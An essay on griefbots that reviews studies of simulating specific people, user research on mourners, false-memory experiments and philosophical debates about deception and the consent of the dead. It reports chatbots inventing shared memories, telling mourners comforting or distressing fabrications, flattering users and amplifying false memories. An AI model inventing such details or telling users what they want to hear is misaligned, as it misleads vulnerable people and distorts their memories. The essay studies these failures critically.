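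The most thorough attempt to copy one man is *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., November 2026), which simulated its lead author using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty friends, who had known him for between two and thirteen years, each chatted with both the man and the simulation for up to ten minutes about invented emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and then said which was which. They mistook the simulation for him in 7 of the 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the simulation competed with a human friend pretending to be him, and won seven. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The underlying model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also old by the time the paper appeared.

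The friends' comments are more informative than the score. They recognised his expressions, but several thought the simulation overdid them. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format three times, and used "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, though he usually saved it for the end. It seldom made up facts about him, but it rarely used the ones it had. One friend recognised the real man from his mention of New Orleans, where they had gone together for a bachelor party. The simulation was given the same exchange but made no use of it. Another test came from a friend who insulted the simulation to see what would happen, got no reaction, and said the real man "would've pushed back".

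Manner of speech therefore seems to be the easiest thing for a griefbot to get roughly right, if it has samples to copy. In a small test in *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 students compared a model's reply in a Twitter conversation with the real one and said which sounded more like the original speaker. A third chose the model's reply, 47% chose the real one, and the rest said both. When the researchers paraphrased the conversation before giving it to the model, nobody chose the model's reply.

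### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from the record a griefbot is built on. People write differently to different readers, so a griefbot made from the messages on a daughter's phone can only draw on how her father wrote to her. He might have been ruder in letters to his brother and more frightened when he talked to his doctor. *Who are you?* used messages that its lead author collected from six platforms, but he had written only 39% of them, and he removed sensitive conversations before the simulation could use them. A relative who edits an archive in the same way will leave out quarrels, which the daughter's griefbot would need in order to resemble her father.

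Other errors arise because companies train language models to be helpful, polite assistants, and some of that behaviour remains when a model plays somebody else. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real messages from chatbot users with a model's reconstructions of them. On a five-point scale for qualities such as brevity and informality, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94, though the scorer was a language model. Shi and colleagues found that excessive enthusiasm gave away every model they had not fine-tuned, however many personal details it included. The errors also affect the content of answers. The twins in Peng and colleagues' experiment tended to give socially desirable answers, and were more likely than the people they imitated to say that others are fair and can be trusted. For the same reason, a griefbot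 might well lean towards "Of course I forgive you", even if the father would not have said it.

The simulation that ignored an insult may have done so simply because of its instructions. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that they had instructed it to stay on topic, which would discourage arguing. A builder can rewrite such an instruction, but only if someone notices that the simulation is more agreeable than the man was.

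A language model tends to fill gaps in the record with what is typical. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did, and on average a twin's answer was closer to that of a model with no personal information than to that of the person it imitated. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or income. Richer material can counteract the tendency toward typical answers. In a test on 200 participants, Park and colleagues' fullest simulations agreed with the person they simulated 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, while simulations built from demographic facts agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person. A griefbot with little material to draw on is more likely to resemble the demographic simulations. It would answer as a retired English railwayman might, and the daughter would have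 trouble noticing because her father was in many ways a typical one.

A griefbot also fixes its donor at one age, or blends several. Guo and colleagues gave their simulation increasing amounts of a volunteer's past messages, working back from the latest year. The similarity between its wording and his real replies rose until it had about eight years of messages, then levelled off and declined slightly, possibly because the oldest messages reflected habits he had dropped. They simulated only one person and measured similarity by overlapping words, so the eight-year figure may not apply to anyone else. But people clearly change, and a father who died in 2020 had no opinion on anything that has happened since. A question about what he would think in 2035 could refer to the man as he was when he died or the man he would have become by then, and data from before his death can't settle which.

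### The Colorado study of sixteen bereaved people

None of these experiments involved mourning. Manning and colleagues, at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked what makes a griefbot feel authentic to someone who misses the person. Their 16 participants were aged 22 to 50. Ten chose a grandparent, and the others chose a parent, stepparent, brother or friend. Some of these people had died less than a year earlier, and others more than twenty years earlier.

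Before the session, each participant described the dead person's character and way of communicating in a short survey. The griefbot had only this description and a few details from the start of the session. Participants then chatted over Zoom with two versions of it, in random order, for about 20 minutes each. One wrote in the first person, as the dead person, and the other wrote in the third person, as a kind of family archivist. A researcher with the camera off copied each message into ChatGPT, running GPT-4, checked the reply, edited it lightly if necessary and pasted it back, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The participants had met this researcher beforehand, so they were not deceived about the set-up. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the participants and analysed the interview transcripts and chats for recurring themes.

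Most people found the first-person version more vivid and believable. One man said he felt he was actually talking with his grandfather. A woman whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise. The third-person version encouraged reflection, and some preferred it. One woman called the first-person version "almost too real" and felt the third-person version was less like an impersonation.

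The researchers summarise their main finding as "affect over fact", meaning that participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. Small choices of wording mattered a great deal. One man's griefbot had his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man could not get back into the conversation. Another participant noticed that her grandmother's griefbot used Spanish endearments other than "mija", the only one her grandmother ever said, but she discounted them and carried on. Others complained that the replies were too long and read like emails, when they and the person who died had communicated in short texts.

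Material that the bots invented could also feel right to participants. One griefbot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" The participant was struck by the question and wondered how the bot had come up with it, though GPT-4 could write such a line for almost anybody. In a third-person chat, the bot described a slight shake of the head and a softness in the voice, which a participant felt was true to her grandmother.

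The difference between the two versions mattered less than the researchers expected, because participants often ignored it. Several began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as speaking about their relative. One man asked it whether he was on the right path in life, as if it were his grandfather. When it answered in the third person, he adjusted and said the answer sounded like his grandfather. Nobody did the reverse and treated the first-person version as a narrator. Making a griefbot speak in the third person therefore does not guarantee that users will keep their distance from it.

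Many participants also worried that people might come to depend on the first-person version, though they usually worried about others rather than themselves. A single session cannot show whether they were right.

The study has other limits. Sixteen volunteers who were willing to try a griefbot cannot represent mourners in general, and the researchers note that customs around death differ widely. The labels for the two versions may have shaped what participants expected. A human operator filtered the replies, so participants saw fewer errors than an automatic system would produce but waited much longer for each reply. Nobody compared the replies with anything the dead person had written. The griefbots knew so little that participants had few facts to check, which may partly explain why facts seemed to matter so little to participants. If a griefbot had ten years of real messages to draw on,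 a wrong date or a forgotten holiday might break the effect as quickly as a wrong greeting did.

### What "it sounds like him" is worth

When a user says that a griefbot sounds like her father, her judgment is real evidence of how well it matches his manner of speech. Friends outperformed strangers in Guo and colleagues' test, and the stepson learned something true from a wrong greeting. Such judgments are poor evidence of other kinds of fidelity, partly because people do not seem to listen for them. Before building their simulation, Wellyanto and colleagues had ten groups of three friends try to impersonate one another, then asked how they had decided who was who. Most groups relied on word choice, typing habits, and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely mentioned values and preferences. They had limited opportunity to draw on these, because they had to discuss emergencies and the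 rules discouraged personal questions. The friends identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, and those who were wrong were still 72% confident on average.

A simulation can also predict someone's opinions fairly well without sounding like them. When Park and colleagues replaced people's interviews with bullet-point summaries, which removed their way of talking, the simulations' accuracy on the survey fell by less than one percentage point. It is at least as easy to build a simulation that sounds like the person but has the wrong opinions.

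The result also depends on how well the listener knew the person. Henry, the dying man in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's invented case, wanted his grandchildren to know him. If they were small when he died, they would be more like the strangers in Guo and colleagues' test than the friends, and might prefer a version that his own children would find unconvincing.

A provider that wants users to feel they are talking to the dead person can ask for ratings and adjust the griefbot until they rise. That should get rid of the wrong greetings and the email-length replies. It would not correct a judgement that nobody can check, and it would push the griefbot away from the donor's likely answer if that answer was unwelcome. One woman in the Colorado study found the third-person version more like her grandmother because both talked at her without really conversing. She recognised the habit but did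 not find it comforting, and training on most users' ratings would probably remove it.

Improving accuracy takes a different test. While the donor is alive, a provider could ask them a few hundred questions, keep some of the answers out of the griefbot, and see how often it predicts them, as the survey researchers did. Eternos could have given Michael Bommer such a test. After the donor dies, a provider can still hold back some of their messages and check the griefbot against those. This would catch wrong facts, a wrong tone and some wrong opinions. But the father left no message that answers his daughter's question, so a griefbot built for accuracy would have to tell her that it doesn't know, and she may well find that this doesn't sound like him at all.

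## Do comforting inventions deceive users or change what they remember?

Suppose the daughter's griefbot replies "Of course I do, love" instead of saying it doesn't know. She uploaded her father's messages herself, so she knows that software wrote the reply, but critics think it could still deceive her. Another worry is that in five years she may remember that he forgave her but forget where she got the idea.

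### The charge of deception

Hatherley and colleagues cite critics who fear that users may feel the dead person is not really gone and has in some sense spoken to them. These critics also fear that users may believe someone feels the affection in the replies, when the system cannot provide any emotional give-and-take.

The charge of deception is strongest when it doesn't depend on full belief. If the daughter stops asking her mother whether he ever mentioned the quarrel, or tells her brother that Dad has forgiven her, she is treating an invented sentence as news of her father, whatever she says she believes. She also has a strong motive to do so. Henrickson (2023) quotes an editor of imaginary interviews with the dead as writing that we want the dead to give us information and to know more than we do. A mourner may want the reply to be true so badly that she is less suspicious of it than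 she would be of an ordinary lie. Somebody also chose the first-person grammar, the pet names and the cloned voice, which all encourage her to treat the reply as his.

Affection is harder to check than facts because no archive could confirm it. *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead* (2025) argues that a relationship with a griefbot can support a continuing bond with the person who died, but cannot literally continue the relationship the user had with them. A daughter who takes a griefbot's "love" as one more sign of her father's affection has confused the two relationships.

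Some users talk as if they were really in contact with the dead person. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, a 32-year-old woman in the Colorado study said of her grandmother, "I can see her. I can feel her." A 50-year-old woman typed, "I'd like for you to come to me again." But someone absorbed in pretending might use the same words, so these quotes don't show what either woman believed.

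### The reply from make-believe

Fictionalists reject the charge of deception by denying that users hold the false beliefs. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street is neither lying nor mistaken, because everyone understands that the remark is about a story. Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, apply this idea to Eugenia Kuyda's chatbot of Roman Mazurenko. In a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, they write that Kuyda was not fooled but temporarily imagined that she was talking to Roman, and fell back into the "habits of intimacy" the two had shared.

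The habits Krueger and Osler describe are the ways in which close people talk, steady each other's feelings and spend time together. A widow who used to go over her day with her husband in the evening has also lost those conversations. She can resume them with a griefbot that has his tone and rhythm, without thinking he is alive.

Amy Kurzweil, whose father Ray made Fredbot, and the philosopher Daniel Story (2025) compare griefbots to participatory theatre. Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the comparison with *Dionysus in 69*, a New York production whose spectators once carried the character Pentheus out of the building to save him, so a volunteer from the audience had to improvise the rest of the role. On this view, a griefbot is like an improvising actor who has studied notes on the dead person, and the user helps to write the scene. The daughter who cries at "Of course I do, love" is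 then no more deceived than a theatregoer who cries at a reconciliation on stage.

Older customs also let the living act as if the dead were near. Aeon's *Are chatbots of the dead a brilliant idea or a terrible one* describes Mexico's Day of the Dead and the butsudan, a small household shrine in Japan. These customs only partly support the fictionalist, because many people who keep them believe their dead really do visit.

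Hatherley and colleagues separate two claims. Descriptive fictionalism is the psychological claim that users treat griefbots as make-believe. Evidence that many users lose track of the pretence would count against it. Prescriptive fictionalism holds that users ought to treat griefbots this way, and the same evidence would make that advice more urgent. To help users keep up the pretence, Kurzweil and Story suggest that the software should occasionally "break the fourth wall", stepping out of character to check on the user. Hatherley and colleagues would rather rely on a therapist.

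### Where the make-believe gave way

Christi Angel talked to a simulation of her late partner, Cameroun, and told her story in the 2024 documentary *Eternal You*. She said she knew that it was an AI system, but "my feeling was I was talking to Cameroun". The simulation replied that he was "in hell". Hatherley and colleagues report that Angel, a practising Christian, found this highly distressing.

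Angel knew that a program had written the line about hell, but it still hurt her. A fictionalist can point out that horror films also shake people who don't believe in the monster. But the monster has no place in their lives outside the cinema, whereas Angel had a real partner and a religion in which hell is real. The same could easily happen with good news. If the reply had placed Cameroun in heaven, it might have comforted Angel as much as the actual reply hurt her, and there would have been no distressing scene to put in a film. Public accounts therefore probably miss many cases in which users half believed something pleasant.

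Rebecca Nolan, whose father died when she was 14, later built a griefbot of him called "DadBot". While working on it, she learned that her mother was dying too. She had been wary of the project from the start, but according to a 2025 account by Worth, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, she half hoped that success would spare her from losing her mother as well. She later said that when tools make illogical promises to grieving people, "it's really easy to believe them".

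Nolan formed her hope about what the technology could do before the griefbot was finished, so a reminder during a chat that it was only a simulation would have come too late to correct that hope. The remedy would have to start with how people describe and sell griefbots.

Philosophers have several names for states between belief and pretence. A recalcitrant emotion persists despite a person's own judgement, like fear of a spider she knows is harmless. An alief is an automatic, emotionally charged response that can conflict with belief, such as shuddering on a glass floor one knows will hold. A person can also be in between, neither clearly believing something nor clearly disbelieving it. Joshua Barbeau seems to have been describing one of the first two when he said he knew it was not really Jessica, "but your emotions are not an intellectual thing". Nolan's half-hope sounds more like the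 third.

These cases show that people who know the truth can still stop treating the simulation as pretence, but not how often this happens, because journalists and film-makers choose striking stories. Hatherley and colleagues also object that the strongest versions of the deception charge infantilise grieving people by assuming that grief leaves them unable to tell fiction from reality. They add that creating a sense of reality is part of the purpose in therapy, and compare it to a placebo, which can help even though it involves some deception. This comparison gives more support to the claim that griefbots can help than to the claim that they are honest.

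Their argument also depends on a clinician being involved. Therapists who use imagined conversations with the dead already avoid them with some patients, including those who have symptoms of delusion or whose religious convictions rule out a purely symbolic conversation. A consumer app cannot take that precaution if it never asks users about their religion.

One of Krueger and Osler's own examples shows a further gap in fictionalism. Roman's chatbot had a menu option for advice. A friend who used it said that it raised questions he had never asked Roman, and that the answers helped him get to know Roman more deeply. He may have known he was talking to a chatbot and still added what it told him to his picture of the real man. This may have been reasonable, since another friend said the phrases were really Roman's. But if a chatbot composes its own answers, even wise advice might have nothing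 to do with Roman.

### The Fudan study of 26 users

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) asked what happens to memory over longer use. They interviewed 26 people in China who had used griefbots for between one month and two years, recruiting them from social media where people discuss digital mourning. Participants were 17 to 40 years old, and 20 were women. Half had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. The others had simulated a boyfriend, a brother, an uncle, a friend, a teacher and a celebrity. Seventeen used Doubao, a general chatbot from ByteDance, either alone or with other software. Li and Lan held the interviews by audio call, each lasting 40 minutes to an hour, then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

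Much of what participants said fits the fictionalist account. S5, a 24-year-old woman, felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the griefbot, she felt that her grandmother was forgiving her. She said, "I know it is not real," but it made her feel better anyway. Another time, the griefbot wrote that it wished to hug her and then apologised that it could "only hug you in emptiness". Its admission that it had no body moved her more than ever, and she replied, "I'm sorry, grandma." So a reminder that the user is talking to a machine may not interrupt the fiction if it comes in the dead person's voice.

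Some of the griefbots' mistakes made users reconsider what they were talking to. But one user, S9, whose griefbot kept forgetting things, decided that this was normal for a man of his uncle's age.

Participants shaped the griefbots from the beginning. S17, a 29-year-old woman, gave hers warm memories of her grandmother, some regrets from the old woman's youth and her illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. S1 wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. When the replies sounded wrong, users corrected them. S8 told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

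This selection can reinforce itself. The griefbot has little to draw on besides what the user has told it, so it repeats the same stories, and each repetition strengthens the user's memory of them at the expense of others. S13 said that her memories of her grandmother had been vague and that the chats deepened them. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy saw a cruder version of this loop when they tried You, Only Virtual on their own data. They had to describe the character's personality and entered phrases such as "funny and kind", which the chatbot then repeated relentlessly.

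Li and Lan also found that users idealised the dead. S8's father had been stubborn and stern, and she said she would gradually forget this because "I don't want my father to become like that". The software gave her a simulated father who could accept correction, which the real one apparently didn't do easily, but it did not impose this idealised picture on her.

The most troubling change came when users brought new material into the conversation. S16 showed his griefbot recent photographs of his village and felt that the relationship was continuing. When S17 showed hers an old photograph, it replied in her grandmother's voice that the day had been very windy, and that S17 had refused to wear her scarf when told to and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. S17 could not remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten a real event or the software had made one up.

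S17 had lost confidence in her ability to tell whether a memory was true, although she had not acquired a false one by the time of the interview. Such doubt can lead users to reject true memories as well as accept false ones. Someone who has caught a griefbot inventing a scarf, for example, may later dismiss a real memory as another of its inventions.

The study cannot establish how often either happens. Li and Lan describe a sequence in which reinforcement and idealisation come first and blurring later, but their evidence is what people recalled in interviews, and nobody recorded those people's memories before they began using the chatbots. The interview guide also included a question about whether the AI had "subtly influenced" their memories, which may have suggested the idea to some of them. A more basic problem is that a convincing false memory feels like a real one, so interviews can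 find only the false memories that people already doubt. Li and Lan add that people recruited online may be unusually comfortable with new technology, and that the results may differ depending on whether the deceased was a partner or a grandparent.

### Ward's account of mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, examines this harm in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* on 3 November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarises and quotes the paper. Mnemonic distortion occurs when a griefbot's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of how the user remembers that person. The inventions can add to the user's own memories, crowd them out or, at worst, "supplant" them.

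Ward attributes the risk to "boundary conflation". A griefbot may repeat something the dead woman wrote, extend her known views to a new subject, or make something up. All three appear in the same window and style, from the same apparent speaker. Ward compares this to reading a supposedly factual biography of an author you know well. You recognise much of it as correct, so you trust the parts that are new to you. If some of those are invented and unmarked, your picture of the author changes without your noticing. In the same way, the grandmother's familiar scolding tone makes the unfamiliar scarf believable.

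According to the paper, three further factors make this worse: people overestimate the accuracy of language models, they credit a responsive source with more ability than a static one, and grief can impair their thinking. Ward also rejects the defence that some users only want to feel close to the dead, not to get information. A user who asks her simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, whether or not she wanted one.

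The comparison with biography is weak in one respect, because readers of a biography think they are reading fact. A fictionalist would say that the user of a griefbot knows she is reading something closer to a novel. That knowledge gives her limited protection, because she has to remember where each detail came from as well as the detail itself. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and people often get it wrong. A daughter who knew at the time that software wrote "Of course I do, love" may later still feel that her father forgave her but forget that the words came from a chatbot.

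Users also can't count on noticing errors. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, one interviewee expected to find a griefbot ridiculous if it differed greatly from their memories. That is probably right about large differences, but the scarf was dangerous because it was plausible.

Ward grants that griefbots may be a valuable way to remember people, and describes the risk of distortion as "contingent on design".

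### Experiments on false memories

Experiments on chatbots and false memory have not used griefbots, but they test parts of the mechanism. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions on a survey form, and others answered questions from a scripted chatbot or one that ran on a language model. Five of the questions contained a false assumption, such as that the robbers had come by car. The language model chatbot also agreed with people's answers and elaborated on them. People who used it formed more than three times as many false memories as those in the control condition and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey, and it misled them on 36.4% of their responses. A week later, the number of these false memories had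 not fallen.

Casual conversation can also introduce errors into memory. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped small errors into its conversations with users. The 180 participants first read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and some did neither. The misleading summary caused false memories, but the misleading chatbot caused more. People also remembered less of the correct information.

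In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), which Li and Lan cite, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether AI-altered pictures produce false memories. Two hundred people looked at a set of images, did an unrelated task and then saw a second set. One group of 50 saw the same images again, and the others saw versions that AI had edited, turned into video, or both. AI-edited images turned into video produced 2.05 times as many false memories as the unchanged images, and people were somewhat more confident in those memories.

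These participants recalled material that meant little to them and that they had seen only once, shortly before. A daughter's memory of her father is richer and she has gone over it many times, so a single false sentence should do less damage to the central parts of it. Small episodes from childhood, such as a windy day, are easier to distort. The experimenters also planted errors on purpose, whereas a griefbot's inventions are accidental and may be less effective at changing memories. However, the participants had one short session, while some of S17's fellow interviewees had used griefbots for two years. The agreeable language model in the robbery experiment also behaved much as a griefbot does when it confirms whatever the user half remembers.

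The participants had no particular reason to distrust what they read, while users of griefbots know that the software can invent. An older experiment suggests that this knowledge offers limited protection. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students short stories containing false statements about the world and later tested their general knowledge. The students used the errors as answers, and warning them beforehand that fiction contains mistakes did not reduce this. Having them press a key whenever they spotted an error reduced it but did not eliminate it. People can therefore learn false facts from what they know is fiction, so treating a griefbot as make-believe may not protect users' memories.

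### Photographs and family stories distort too

People can misremember the dead without a chatbot's influence. They rebuild an event each time they recall it and fill gaps with what seems likely. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist writes that she doesn't trust her memories of her own life and has no better reason to trust her memories of a dead loved one. Mourners also choose which memories to keep. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* discusses the views of the philosopher Michael Cholbi, who describes grief as selective and guided by the mourner's emotional needs. S8 might have forgotten her father's sternness even without a chatbot.

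Ordinary keepsakes can also mislead. In *A picture is worth a thousand lies* (2002), Wade, Garry and colleagues showed 20 adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, half remembered at least something about the ride, which never took place. In *True photographs and false memories* (2004), Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues told 45 students a false story about a prank at primary school and gave about half of them their real class photograph from that year. About two-thirds of those with the photograph came to remember the prank, compared with roughly a quarter of the others.

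This last result complicates Ward's contrast with photographs, which SmarterArticles describes as safe for memory because they contain no new claims about the person. The class photograph contained no claims either, but it made someone else's claim more convincing. S17 was in a similar position, since the griefbot gave her a story to go with a real photograph she had supplied.

Cholbi thinks that photographs, videos and letters already convey the dead more vividly than an avatar can, which makes the avatar superfluous and possibly harmful. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* gives the opposing case of a teenager who might in time forget how it felt to have her father love and guide her. A griefbot with his jokes and way of giving advice might bring that feeling back where photographs might not. Because forgetting also changes what people remember, a fair comparison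 has to weigh what a griefbot revives against what it falsifies, but nobody has measured both.

The counter-case refutes the claim that griefbots would corrupt an otherwise accurate memory, but it doesn't show that they add no risk of their own. Telakivi regards conversational AI as a "quasi-social" partner in shared remembering, a category of its own between a tool and a person. If S17's aunt had told the scarf story, she might have been wrong, but unlike the griefbot, she might also have been there. S17 could have asked her how she knew, or asked another relative. If the aunt said "I remember that too," two people's memories would agree, but the same words from the griefbot aren't evidence, because it may only be repeating what S17 typed last month or finishing a plausible scene.

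A griefbot also differs from the voice a mourner imagines at a graveside because its replies surprise her, as a real person's would. It speaks in the first person, as if it had witnessed the event, and she can get as many replies as she wants. When someone tells a family story at a wedding, others can object, but conversations with a griefbot mostly happen in private.

Unlike an old letter, a chatbot can also change without warning, for example after a software update. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical man named Otto who relies on a chatbot to remember his life. If the company moves his past conversations behind a paywall, the chatbot may fill the gap with popular places in New York, and Otto may come to remember visits he never made.

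### Marking answers as recorded, inferred or invented

If the trouble comes from mixing three kinds of reply, an obvious remedy is to label each answer, or each part of one, as recorded by the dead person, inferred by the software from the record, or made up by the software. Labels on individual sentences resemble the repeated checking that helped Marsh and Fazio's readers. A single notice that everything on the screen is AI-generated does not distinguish the three kinds, and it resembles the general warning that failed to help those readers.

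How feasible it is to label claims as recorded or invented depends on how the griefbot works. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* places HereAfter AI and StoryFile at one end of the range, and these can accurately label everything as recorded. A system that looks up passages before writing a reply could show them beside each claim, but a fine-tuned model has no such passages to show. Asking the model to label its own sentences is risky because it can invent labels as easily as details, and a false "recorded" label would do more harm than no label. The software would need to check each claim against the archive separately.

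The scarf reply shows that marks would have to apply to individual words and details. If the photograph shows hair blowing about, "windy" is an inference. The refusal and the scarf around the neck are inventions, unless an old message mentions them. "Of course I do, love" also mixes supported and invented content, because the father's messages may well contain "love" but certainly don't contain the forgiveness. A single mark on the whole reply would have to reflect its least supported part, or the familiar word would make the rest seem better supported than it is.

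The boundary between inferred and invented is less clear. "He would have been proud of your new job" might be based on twenty messages about hard work or on how fathers generally behave. A user needs to know which, and perhaps how well the system predicted messages it had not seen. Even "recorded" can mislead, because people write "I'm fine" when they aren't. Many griefbots in the Fudan study had only the user's memories to draw on, with no archive written by the dead person. Their best-supported answers would need a fourth mark, "you told me this", so that users don't mistake their own words for confirmation.

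A user who has just read that her father forgives her may not want the sentence marked "invented". A provider has little reason to insist, because users tend to care more about emotional fit than accuracy, as Hulick (2026) reports in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*. The software could hide the marks until the user taps a sentence, but people would then seldom look at them. The marks would also have to appear outside the character's voice, since S5's griefbot admitted its limits from inside the story and drew her further in. Even then, users would not have the marks in front of them when they later recalled the conversation. Li and Lan call for research on how to introduce and signpost such virtual memories, and the obvious experiment would test people weeks later, without showing them the marks.

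A stricter design would let a griefbot wish the user luck with an exam, which nobody will later mistake for a childhood memory, but would forbid it from inventing events from their shared past. When shown the old photograph, it could have asked S17 what she remembered of that day. If she remembered nothing, she would still have known that the memory was missing.

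## Can the dead be wronged, and whose consent counts?

Even a griefbot that never invented a shared memory would speak as someone who cannot object. The daughter's father never agreed to have a chatbot text her as him after his death. Many people feel that this matters for his sake as well as hers. But he will never learn about the griefbot, be embarrassed by it or lose anything to it, so the claim that it could wrong him needs an argument.

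### Can anything be bad for a dead person?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. He also held that good and bad consist in what we feel. Extended to what happens after a death, the argument runs as follows:

1. Something can be bad for a person only if that person experiences it, or at least exists when it happens.
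2. A dead person experiences nothing and no longer exists.
3. So nothing anyone does with a dead person's messages can be bad for that person.

An Epicurean can still object to a griefbot because of what it does to the daughter, but not on her father's behalf.

The requirement of experience is easier to attack. Thomas Nagel pointed out in *Death* (1970) that if a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, this seems bad for him even if he never finds out. Similarly, if colleagues secretly built a chatbot of a living man to amuse themselves, most people would say they had wronged him, even if he never heard of it. But that man still exists, so an Epicurean can give up the requirement of experience and keep the requirement of existence.

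George Pitcher (1984), in *The Misfortunes of the Dead*, argued that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person who was once alive, not their ashes. He denied that this means later events cause earlier ones. If the world were destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, he wrote, that would make it true that Reagan was the second-to-last president while he was still in office. In the same way, a betrayal after death makes it true that the person, while alive, was someone whose trust others were going to betray.

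Joel Feinberg adopted Pitcher's account in *Harm to Others*, published the same year. He defined harm as a setback to an interest, meaning a stake in how things turn out. People have a stake in their reputation, their children's welfare and the survival of their life's work, which can all go well or badly after they die. He also distinguished the fulfilment of a desire, which depends only on what happens, from satisfaction, which is a feeling. A person's desires can therefore be fulfilled or thwarted after death, even though the person can no longer feel satisfied.

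If the father cared while he was alive that nobody should put words in his mouth, a griefbot could therefore harm him. But people want many things that have little to do with their own lives. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and hoping that she recovers from an illness. If she recovers years later and he never hears of it, his life has hardly gone better. Feinberg's account needs to exclude desires like this, and it is not obvious whether desires about griefbots should be excluded too. A desire about how one's own name and voice are used seems close enough to one's life to count, but it is less clear that a grandfather's wish to be remembered with a photo album rather than a chatbot does.

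An Epicurean can also reply that no day of the father's life would have gone differently without the griefbot. Pitcher and Feinberg have to accept that a life can be worse even if no moment in it was worse. That sounds right to many people when they think of betrayal, but others will never accept it. Even those who accept it need to know what the person cared about. Jessica Pereira died in 2012 and could not have had an opinion on GPT-3, so anyone who asks whether Project December wronged her has to work from her more general attitudes, such as her views on privacy.

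There is good reason to honour a written refusal even if ignoring it could not harm the person who wrote it, because living people, Epicureans included, benefit from being able to trust that others will keep to their last wishes. This reason is much weaker for people who left no instructions, and they are the majority of those whom griefbots have imitated so far.

### Dignity and replacement

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi argue from dignity. They regard the data a person leaves behind as an "informational corpse" that, as Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska quote them, "may not be used solely as a means to an end, such as profit". Their model is the code of ethics for museums, which requires respect for human remains. They are especially worried that a company that shows the dead as they were will probably lose to one that shows whichever version people most enjoy consuming.

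This argument works best against commercial abuse. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a free, ad-supported app called MaNana. While a woman is cooking carbonara from her late grandmother's recipe, her grandmother's griefbot advises her to order a portion from a delivery service. The grandmother would never have said this, and the company is using her voice to sell food. The argument is much weaker against projects like Ahmad's Grandpabot, which he made so his children could know their grandfather.

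The comparison with a corpse is also inexact. A person has one body, but messages exist in copies on at least two phones, and half of each conversation belongs to somebody else. Museums also display and study human remains, so the comparison supports careful use better than a ban. Öhman and Floridi nevertheless proposed to ban griefbots of relatives and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think this is unworkable, partly because providers would struggle to verify what the donor agreed to. They suggest that providers ask the person building the griefbot questions during the process, such as whether the donor ever said how they wanted to be remembered. Such a question may make a thoughtful user stop, but anyone determined to continue still can. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also acknowledge that critics in medicine and human rights law find "dignity" too vague to decide cases.

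Adam Buben worries more about replacement. In *Technology of the Dead* (2015), he contrasts objects that help us remember someone with technology that lets us use the person as a resource. A photograph reminds its owner that its subject is gone, but an interactive imitation can supply some of what that person used to provide, such as advice or company, so the owner may be tempted to feel that nobody is missing. Patrick Stokes shares this worry in *Digital Souls* (2021). He thinks the dead persist in a limited sense, as particular people we still love, although they no longer have experiences. On that view, we still owe them something, and it would be disloyal to replace them with a more convenient substitute.

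The woman in the Fudan study who expected to forget her father's sternness comes close to what Buben feared. But his argument depends on how people use griefbots, which varies. Ahmad's children had no memories of their grandfather for the software to replace. A widower who remarries for company also replaces some of what his late wife gave him, and few people think he wrongs her. A sceptic can answer Stokes that what persists is our memory of the dead, so damaging it harms us rather than the dead.

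### What exactly did the person agree to?

Whichever of these views is right, it would help to know what the dead person wanted. But "she consented" can mean several things, and agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the others.

| What a person may agree to | Example | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The use of their data | Letting relatives read a diary | Whether software may write new sentences in the diarist's name |
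| Imitation | Recording phrases for a cloned voice | What the voice may talk about, and to whom |
| An audience and a purpose | Comforting one's parents at home | A television interview, an advertisement or a court hearing |
| Later changes | A griefbot that runs on a particular model at a particular company | A new model, a new owner or new source material |

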